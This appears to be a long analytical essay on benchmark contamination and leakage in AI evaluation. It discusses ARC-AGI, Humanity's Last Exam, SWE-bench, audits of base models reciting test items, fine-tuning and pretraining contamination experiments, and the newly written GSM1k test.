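The standard prompt quoted in Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes the model as an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer". That hint is useful when the trap is to do a sum and ignore the falling grapes. Someone asking an assistant about their own plate wouldn't give it, so the score may overstate how often a model notices such things without the hint.

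How much these lapses matter is also debatable. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI compares them to human cognitive biases and suspects that models will usually catch such mistakes during longer work, but offers no measurements of this. It reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from GSM8K, the arithmetic test, that people also get wrong.

If the public file is small, memorising its questions can't explain a rise of 45 points. The models may have become better at working out what happens in ordinary situations, or they may have been trained on many other trick questions and learned to answer as if there were always a catch. A test could distinguish these explanations by including questions that look like tricks but have the obvious answer, such as one in which Omar reads the maker's name through the bottom of a glass plate without turning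 it over.

### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People made every task by hand and gave each a different rule, so that nobody could prepare for a particular one.

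The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) lists 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden tasks, half of them "semi-private" and half fully private. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses the semi-private tasks for commercial models, because testing those models means sending the questions to computers that their developers control. It keeps the fully private tasks for contest entries, which run for up to 12 hours under conditions it sets, with no internet connection.

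The fully private tasks come about as close as possible to ruling out recall, but benchmark-specific optimisation can still raise scores on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that NVARC won with 24 per cent. NVARC's system had never encountered the private tasks, but it had trained heavily on artificial puzzles made for the purpose, which the contest allowed.

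Chollet and colleagues believe that something similar has happened with commercial models, whether or not anyone intended it. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, and the prompt they gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither the test nor its colours. The model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the test's colour code. It had evidently learned a good deal about ARC-AGI during training.

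This is convincing evidence of familiarity, which was to be expected because the public tasks had been online for years. It isn't evidence that hidden tasks leaked. Chollet and colleagues also say they can't measure how much the familiarity helped.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how training on invented puzzles could help a model a great deal with hidden tasks. A developer can have the model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the practice puzzles may be so numerous and varied that few hidden tasks differ much from them. This works best when the hidden tasks are the same kinds as the public ones.

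In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation therefore made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. The games are small and come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. At launch, the best model scored 0.5 per cent.

These are some later results from ARC Prize:

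| Model (all 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In July, GPT-5.6 solved more than nine in ten of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks but scored under 8 per cent on the games in the next test in the series. The series is supposed to measure how well a system learns any new skill, and for that purpose the high score on hidden grid puzzles was a poor guide to performance on the games. If the capability in question is only finding a rule from a few pairs of grids, the low score is no objection, because the games don't test that.

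The scoring exaggerates the contrast because a player's score on each level depends on the square of its efficiency compared with people. A model that takes three times as many moves as people to finish a level gets only 11 per cent for it, so GPT-5.6 may have finished considerably more than 8 per cent of the levels.

ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100 per cent because at least two people, not necessarily the same two, solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, argues that the foundation's own technical paper implies a human score of about 53 per cent.

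By September, the games were saturated too, as the grids had been. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's system for preserving its earlier reasoning between moves. With that system, it used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. Scores on a test with hidden questions, built to differ from its public examples, had risen from almost nothing to saturation in under six months.

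Developers could have trained on games of this general type once the format was public, and results from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, give some evidence on whether they did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared the model's jump on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two rivals and improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre.

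Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game may be an isolated slip, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while losing badly overall. That's a fair answer on the single game, but it doesn't explain why the overall gain was so much smaller on Witness. Most likely, Opus 5 had improved at such games in general, but more at the kind in the famous test. Ning later said that the gains on Witness were real and broad but far smaller.

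ARC Prize doesn't treat GPT-6's scores as proof of general intelligence. The foundation points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The public questions of Humanity's Last Exam still separate the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues calculated its index as 0.22, based on a spread of 11.4 points among the top five models. This is partly because Phan and colleagues had filtered out questions that the models of the time could answer, which left later models plenty of room to improve.

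Scores have since passed 50 per cent. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports 53 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which refused to answer 9 per cent of the questions. If those refusals counted as failures, it was right on about 58 per cent of the questions it attempted. Tabbit reports 59.1 per cent for Fable 5.1, with other Claude models supplying a small part of the output as a fallback. Some or all of the six-point improvement could therefore come from how refusals were handled.

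Nobody knows what a perfect solver would score on the exam. A close review of its physics questions found that about one in six official answers was faulty, so someone who answered them all correctly would have scored about 84 per cent on that group. The reviewers didn't sample the whole exam, and other subjects may have more or fewer errors. As models approach the ceiling, differences between their scores will depend more on whether they happen to match the faulty answers. Frequent matches would suggest a leak, as would a much lower score on the exam's private questions.

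### What hiding the questions protects

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple formula for how well a single question separates the best models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and φ is largest when the two are equal. A question that is far too easy or far too hard does not distinguish between those models. The last term reduces the question's value according to its exposure, z, which ranges from 0 to 1. The formula is an assumption, not an estimate from data, but the definition of z is useful. z can rise because the question itself is in the training data, close variants are public, or developers have trained for the format.

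Secrecy prevents only the first of these. A question about Omar's plate can stay secret while thousands of people post similar puzzles about upturned bowls. Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed in a controlled experiment that training on duplicates of some items can raise scores on unseen items of the same test. A high score on hidden questions is therefore good evidence against memorised answers but much weaker evidence of class robustness.

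Hidden questions also become less secret with use, because every test of a commercial model sends them to its developer's computers. The test's makers may have a promise that nobody will keep the questions, but they can't check.

Even if the questions stay secret, a developer who sees the scores may pick a version of a model that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each of which would solve half of all such tasks in the long run, and sees each one's score on 120 hidden tasks. Chance will typically move a score by 4.6 points in either direction. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 7 points too high, and the developer will naturally release that version. The ARC-AGI-2 contest guarded against this by using the semi-private tasks for its running leaderboard and the private ones for the final result.

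Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping questions secret, replacing them continually, and publishing the procedures for writing and checking them. Replacing questions limits the damage from a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from training for the format if the format stays the same. Replacement is also expensive, because fewer and fewer people can write questions that are hard enough for the best models.

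Secrecy also makes errors in a test's answers harder to find. The reviewers could find the faulty physics answers only because those questions were public.

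## Audits of training data and experiments that add test items to it

When a test's questions are public, researchers can audit a finished model or its training data for them. They can also add test items to the training data in an experiment and measure how much scores rise. Audits examine models that people use, but they seldom show how much a leak raised scores. Experiments measure that effect, though usually in smaller models and with more exposure to the test items.

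### Getting a model to recite a test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), an audit from November, examined what base models write after they answer a test question. A base model has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned, so it keeps continuing the text after it has given an answer. Given five solved questions and a sixth without an answer, it will answer the sixth and then write a seventh question in the same style. Testing software normally cuts it off after the answer, but the auditors removed the cut-off and read what came next.

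Most of the extra questions should be ones the model invented. The auditors compared each one with the test questions that were not in the input. They counted a leak only if the model had reproduced the whole question, any options or accompanying passage, and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. A model is very unlikely to produce such a match by reasoning. One problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, contains the misspelling "examble", and two of the four models reproduced the misspelling too.

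These are the shares of test items that each base model recited in full, for seven of the 20 tests:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
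| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE often reproduced items in the order of the test file. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it wrote out 15 more, 14 of which matched the test exactly. This suggests that it trained on a copy of the whole file, since web pages that quote individual questions wouldn't preserve the order. According to Baidu's release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the published weights come from the end of pre-training on 33.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), before any later stage. The leak therefore happened in pre-training, though the audit doesn't show whether anyone at Baidu knew about it.

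The matches in the WinoGrande row are a false alarm, because a model that has just read one sentence of a pair can write the other without having seen it in training. The auditors warn against treating these matches as leakage, and all four models had similar match rates.

A leakage rate of zero doesn't prove that the training data were clean, because a model may have learned from an item that it can't recite. The strict rule, which counts an item as leaked only if the solution matches as well as the question, also misses some obvious cases. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8 per cent of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1 per cent count as leaked under this rule.

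Most people use models that have had further training and stop after answering. To look for leaks in one of these, the auditors repeated a probe by R40 Research on coding tasks with hidden grading tests. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned a rule that was in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with one task for the older Kimi K3. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests enforced, although the task specified none. This is weaker evidence than a recited question, because the model could have learned the standard ranges from harmony textbooks and the auditors relied on an automatic judge to count the cases. R40 Research had found that the model kept following a hidden rule after the researchers edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain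 without a leak.

### Marking the leaked items wrong

The auditors estimated how much the leaks mattered by calculating an "Anti-Hack score" for each model, which counts every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. Even the small losses are partly an artefact of including the WinoGrande matches, which account for about a third of DeepSeek's loss.

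The adjusted score understates ability because it counts every leaked item as wrong, even though the model might have solved some of them anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91 to 17 per cent, but 80 per cent of the items were counted as wrong because they had leaked, so it could not have scored above 20 per cent however good it was at arithmetic.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison between the questions a model recited and those it didn't. On GSM8K, ERNIE correctly answered about 92 per cent of the recited questions and 86 per cent of the others. The gap was much larger on GPQA, where it scored 76 per cent on recited questions and 50 per cent on the rest. The other three models scored between 48 and 51 per cent on GPQA as a whole, so ERNIE's lead there seems to come almost entirely from leaked questions, whereas most of its GSM8K score doesn't depend on them.

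If all 20 tests are rescored using only the items counted as unrecited, ERNIE averages about 84 and stays in first place. That average is probably too high, because it treats nearly all of HumanEval+ as new to a model that could recite the questions, and other undetected leaks would also inflate it. But ERNIE fell from first to last because leaked items were given no credit, so the fall doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models.

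### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI produced this version of SWE-bench in 2024, with software engineers reviewing each problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

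OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for features that the report hadn't asked for. The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who did only what the reports asked might score around 84 per cent, compared with the best published score of 80.9 per cent.

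The other reason was exposure to the test material during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible, enough to add six points to its score. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. Experienced Django programmers might remember that too, and the model could have learned it from release notes without ever seeing the test. But passing still depended on knowledge of what Django's developers had done next, which is different from the ability to fix the bug.

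OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. The GPT-5.2 case is less convincing because the model had received a hint describing most of the fix it produced. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number and replied with the replacement code and the line numbers of the change. The test shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each could recall, so it is unclear how much this raised their scores.

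OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after it found fewer and milder signs of exposure there. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI later estimated, in an audit titled *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 per cent of those problems were broken too, and it withdrew the recommendation. Fewer than 20 per cent of the problems remained unsolved by then, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have come from tests that accept incomplete fixes, and others from lucky guesses or memory.

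### What developers' filters can catch

Most developers try to remove test items from their training data. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how the models' developers searched all their training data for documents that shared a sequence of eight tokens with any item from 208 tests, giving more weight to rare sequences. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026 per cent of documents matched.

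That percentage is a poor measure of exposure, because one document can contain a whole test. The developers removed matches only for the 18 tests on which they report results. Anyone who tries the models on one of the other 190 may be using questions that the developers found in the training data but did not remove.

*K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the search won't find paraphrased or translated items. Spiesberger and colleagues studied how common semantic duplicates are and how they affect scores.

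### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched all the fine-tuning data and a 1 per cent sample of the pre-training text, about 260 gigabytes in total, for duplicates of items from four tests. The tests were MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries with two suspects) and ZebraLogic (grid puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who owns what).

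The researchers first used an embedding program to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. For every programming problem, they took the closest matches in each dataset and had a language model decide whether solving the training example would be enough to solve the test item. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first model accepted.

They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9 per cent of the CodeForces problems, but none for MuSR. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test in the data for Olmo's last stage of training, which the Olmo team has since corrected. That stage had raised Olmo's ZebraLogic score only from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent, so half a test can leak without the model scoring close to perfectly on that half. The stage rewards the model for correct answers to the puzzles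 it attempts, which does little to make it memorise the text.

The MBPP result is unsurprising, since the exercises include tasks that any large collection of programming lessons will cover, such as keeping the even numbers in a list and computing the volume of a sphere. A student who learned Python from a textbook would have met many of the same tasks, and nobody would call that cheating. The result may show only that MBPP tests standard skills. The score still has some meaning, but MBPP is a poor way to find out how a model copes with an unfamiliar problem.

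Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed up to 30 per cent of certain kinds of duplicate and they searched only part of the data. But false positives could inflate the figures. For CodeForces, the judges confirmed 1,150 of more than 100,000 candidate pairs, and a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent could produce that many. The first judge accepted none of the 46 CodeForces non-duplicates in the researchers' check, but by the rule of three, that is still compatible with a rate of about 6 per cent. The second judge presumably removed many mistakes, but it is unclear how many. The MBPP figure is much more reliable, because about 40 per cent of the sampled matches were duplicates.

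The researchers also ran the confirmed duplicates through published filtering methods. The most effective, a search for shared strings of 50 characters that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 per cent of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9 and 0.6 per cent. These figures may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned its data with a similar method, which may have removed the easiest duplicates to catch. Still, a search for matching text could not be expected to find most of the CodeForces duplicates, because in 63 per cent of the pairs the training example had a different problem statement and shared only the algorithm.

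A developer who filtered training data strictly enough to remove every duplicate of MBPP would also have to delete much of the beginner's material on Python.

### Fine-tuning on half a test

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how duplicates of test items in training data affect scores. They split MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions that Olmo trained on.

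Each MuSR story comes from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity, so the researchers made duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree or changing branches that didn't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, shuffled them, or replaced colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the exercises and wrote new solutions.

| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen | Exact copies: unseen | Duplicates: seen | Duplicates: unseen |
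|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The MuSR duplicates in the table are the most heavily altered ones, and the ZebraLogic duplicates are paraphrases.

On MuSR, Olmo improved by more than 20 points on both halves, and it made no difference whether the training items were copies or duplicates. It had evidently learned how to solve this kind of mystery, or at least how to handle stories built to this plan, rather than memorized answers. For the unseen half, the training items were only other puzzles from the same generator, so a developer who had never looked at the test but had generated 125 similar mysteries might well have achieved the same gain. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. After three rounds of training, Olmo reached about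 82 per cent when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the solutions, compared with about 86 per cent when Opus wrote them.

On MBPP, adding exact copies of test items to the training data raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half of the benchmark and 2.4 points on the unseen half, which is the pattern expected from memorisation. Duplicates raised scores on both halves by seven to nine points, but the gain on the unseen half is only about one and a half times its standard error and could be chance.

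Duplicates had almost no effect on Olmo's ZebraLogic score. When the researchers combined all three kinds of change, the score fell by almost nine points on both halves. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo had already trained on copies of about half the puzzles, including many in the supposedly unseen half.

A further experiment tested whether any material on the same subject would have the same effect. Fine-tuning on the training texts most similar to the test items, excluding duplicates, did not clearly change the MuSR or MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9 per cent.

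### Do the gains transfer?

The paper's title claims that benchmarks test shallow generalisation. The MuSR results strongly support the gain on unseen items of the same test, but the claim that related tests don't benefit depends on the control tests.

For MuSR, the control was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo scored 28 per cent on it before fine-tuning and between 27 and 30 per cent after training on copies or duplicates. Guessing would score about 24 per cent, so these scores are too close to chance to reliably show a moderate improvement in reasoning. For ZebraLogic, the control was ARC-Challenge, a test of school science unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Olmo scored about 50 per cent on it throughout, but there is no particular reason to expect practice at grid puzzles to improve science scores.

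HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was the only control that was both within Olmo's ability and a test of the same skill. After fine-tuning on MBPP duplicates, Olmo's HumanEval score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Fine-tuning on exact copies produced no such gain. This result contradicts the claim, since training on varied solutions to Python exercises apparently made the model better at writing Python.

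Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and call the flat control results only weak evidence against transfer. It is still unclear how far a gain on unseen items extends beyond the test, and the answer probably differs between murder-mystery and Python tasks.

The effect may also depend on the kind of test. Programs generated the MuSR stories and ZebraLogic puzzles, so the two halves of each test follow the same plan. People wrote the MBPP exercises, and exact copies of one half raised scores on the unseen half very little. If other hand-written tests behave the same way, leaking half the items would mostly inflate scores on that half.

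### A realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on duplicates is an extreme case, so the researchers estimated how common duplicates are in real data. They sampled matches for MBPP exercises from the closest 0.1 per cent of the data, and about 40 per cent of these were duplicates. About four in every 10,000 training examples should therefore be duplicates of any given exercise.

They applied this rate to MuSR. A clean training set had 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. In a contaminated set, 500 of these made way for four duplicates of each of the 125 seen mysteries. A third version used exact copies instead. They trained three base models on each set, going through the data ten times. These are the scores on the unseen half, where a guesser would get 50 per cent:

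| Model | Clean | Duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Duplicates added 10 to 11 points in every case. The clean and contaminated Olmo models were level after five passes through the data. The gap between them appeared only late in training, and part of it came from the clean model getting worse. The two Qwen models already showed a significant difference after five passes.

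After training on exact copies of test items, Qwen3.5 scored 100 per cent on the mysteries it had seen. It scored 75.0 per cent on the unseen ones, nearly 12 points above the clean model. It had therefore memorised the leaked items and also become better at similar ones.

I doubt that the dose is natural. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are very common, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Because the researchers duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, one training example in 20 was a murder mystery with two suspects. A developer who wasn't preparing for MuSR would be unlikely to assemble such a collection. The experiment is a better model of benchmark-specific optimisation than of accidental exposure.

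The models also had a lot to gain from basic practice. Olmo started at 49.8 per cent on the unseen half, no better than chance. A stronger model that already solved most of the mysteries would learn less from 500 more.

### Putting a mathematics test into pre-training

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models from scratch on educational web pages mixed with copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, the larger set of competition problems that MATH-500 comes from.

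The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The researchers added 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems to different models' training text, removing ordinary text to keep the total the same. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's.

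Adding up to ten copies of the test problems to the training data had hardly any effect on the number solved. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply, and at the highest numbers of copies some models solved nearly all the problems. The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Accuracy on these altered problems fell to between 0 and 0.04 per cent at every number of copies reported, up to 316. The models had learned to reproduce solutions but couldn't adapt them to the altered problems.

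Even one copy left a trace, though. Researchers measure how well a model predicts a text by its loss, which is high when the next token surprises the model. As models grow and train for longer, their loss tends to follow the formula

L = E + k × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, k and α are constants, and E is a floor that no amount of computation would get below. For clean training data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.594 on the MATH solutions. Almost every model that had trained on one or more copies did better than that. In this sense a single leak was worth more than unlimited computation. The estimate comes from five small models and assumes that the curve continues forever, so the comparison with infinity shouldn't be taken literally. But it does show that loss can reveal a leak too small to affect the score.

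Further training could undo the effect of leaked test solutions. When the researchers continued training on fresh web text, up to 16 times the original amount, clean models got better at predicting the MATH solutions and heavily contaminated ones got worse. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems similarly lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more. Yet in 14 of 17 cases it lowered the loss on problems with altered numbers. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised, and the forgetting had the larger effect. A model's test score can therefore fall after fine-tuning even when its mathematical ability has improved.

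### Temperature and length

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the already very low scores of models that had seen ten copies or fewer of the test items, and it cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

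Reciting is fragile because one wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. If the model had a 99 per cent chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37 per cent of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2 per cent of the time. Measured accuracy followed a similar pattern. For the largest model trained with 316 copies, the higher temperature cut accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and almost to zero on those of 400.

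In practice, a model becomes less likely to make an error as it gets further into a memorised text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at position t in a solution usually followed E + A × t^(−α), where the constants now describe one model's progress through the text. If E is above zero, some uncertainty remains at every position, and the chance of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the uncertainty disappears fast enough for the model to recite a solution of any length. Raising the temperature reduces the effective value of α, which can move a model from perfect recitation to failure.

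Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using sampling temperature to test for contamination when the training data are secret. This might work on models that can only recite memorized answers. But a model that can solve the problem can recover from an odd choice of word and still reach the answer, so a high score at high temperature would not rule out that the model had also seen the test items in training.

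### From 344 million parameters to hundreds of billions

ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 280 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as the largest model in the MATH experiment, and it trained on nearly 5,000 times as much text, so the numbers of copies used in that experiment don't apply to it directly. The MATH test would have to appear almost half a million times to make up 2 per cent of ERNIE's training text. Yet ERNIE reproduced nearly all of HumanEval, and it's hard to believe that anyone included that test on such a scale, so large models must be able to memorise from much smaller shares of their data.

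In the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but they also lost the advantage more easily when training continued on fresh text. Commercial models are large and train for a long time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would be stronger or weaker in them than in small models.

The bigger limitation is that these models couldn't do mathematics. Without leaked solutions they solved almost none of the problems, so there was no skill for the leak to improve, and their scores were almost certain to collapse on altered items. The researchers say their experiments can't show how exposure interacts with real reasoning ability in large models. They mention other work in which models memorised logic puzzles and failed on slight variations, but still became better at reasoning.

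The 7-to-9-billion-parameter models in the MuSR experiments could already read a story and follow an argument, and they had worked solutions to learn from. In two of the three models, training on even exact copies of test items raised the score on mysteries they hadn't seen. The MATH experiment is good evidence that a model can pass a published test by recitation alone, but not that a capable model which has seen the test must be doing so.

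## Results on newly written and altered items

If a model has seen a test, a simple way to find out whether its score depends on that is to ask it different questions. Suppose a published arithmetic test contains this item: "A library charges 20 cents a day for each late book, and Ana returns three books five days late. How many dollars does she owe?" The answer is 3.

One option is to write new items of the same kind, such as one about a plumber who charges by the hour. If a model does as well on the new items as on the published ones, its score on the published ones probably didn't depend on having seen those particular questions, though it may still depend on practice with similar ones.

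Another way to alter an item is to keep the problem and reword it. A reworded item might read, "Three of Ana's library books were five days overdue when she brought them back, and the fine was 20 cents per book per day. How much did she owe?" The answer is still $3, so this tests whether a model is robust to changes in wording. A good result is little evidence about whether the model memorised the original, because a model may recognise an old question in new words.

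The last method is to change a detail that affects the answer. If the library charges only for the first late book, Ana owes 1 dollar instead of 3, though most of the text is unchanged. A model that still answers 3 has not applied the new rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats a drop in performance on newly written questions and a drop on altered ones as the same warning sign of benchmark-specific optimisation. It is better to keep the two separate, because a model could do well on one kind of question and still fail the other.

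### GSM1k, a second version of GSM8K

The best-known test of this kind with new items is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Zhang, Da and colleagues set out to recreate GSM8K, the hand-written test of school arithmetic, with all new problems. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on the project. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that needed the same number of steps. Writers could not paraphrase the examples or use a language model.

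They produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded every problem where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit removed a few more. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, and large numbers are harder for models, so the researchers dropped problems until the answer sizes matched. The remaining 1,205 problems are called GSM1k.

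None of this guarantees that the two tests are equally hard, and a drop in scores on GSM1k would mean little if it were harder. Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether the tests were comparable. In the first, 19 people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking out the new one. They succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the new problem in only about one set in 40.

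In the second check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests GSM1k is slightly easier. But with so few people, the check could easily have missed a difference in difficulty of a tenth in either direction.

The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which can't have seen GSM8K because they were trained only on text from before 2021, the year it came out. Each scored about the same on both tests. However, GPT-2's results can't show that the two tests are equally hard, because it could hardly do arithmetic. Its largest version scored 0.9 per cent on the old problems and 0.7 per cent on the new ones.

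The most convincing control comes from the main results. If GSM1k were simply harder, every model should have lost marks on it. These are some of the scores, along with the change that the researchers found when they repeated the comparison using a different prompt:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
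| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Math-Shepherd and Claude 3 Opus had similar scores on the published problems. On the new ones, Math-Shepherd's score fell by seven points and Claude's rose by two. A difference in difficulty should have affected both models similarly, so something about Math-Shepherd's training must have favoured the published problems.

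Of the 63 models in the main comparison, 52 did worse on GSM1k, but only 20 lost three points or more, and a smaller gap could easily be chance. With the other prompt (last column), the gap for Phi-3 medium vanished and one appeared for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues say the general trends were the same with both prompts, and the large gaps for Yi and Math-Shepherd support this. But for any single model, a four-point gap on one prompt is weak evidence.

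Even the models that lost marks could do arithmetic. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model dropped six points and still solved half of the new problems.

### Why the best models didn't drop

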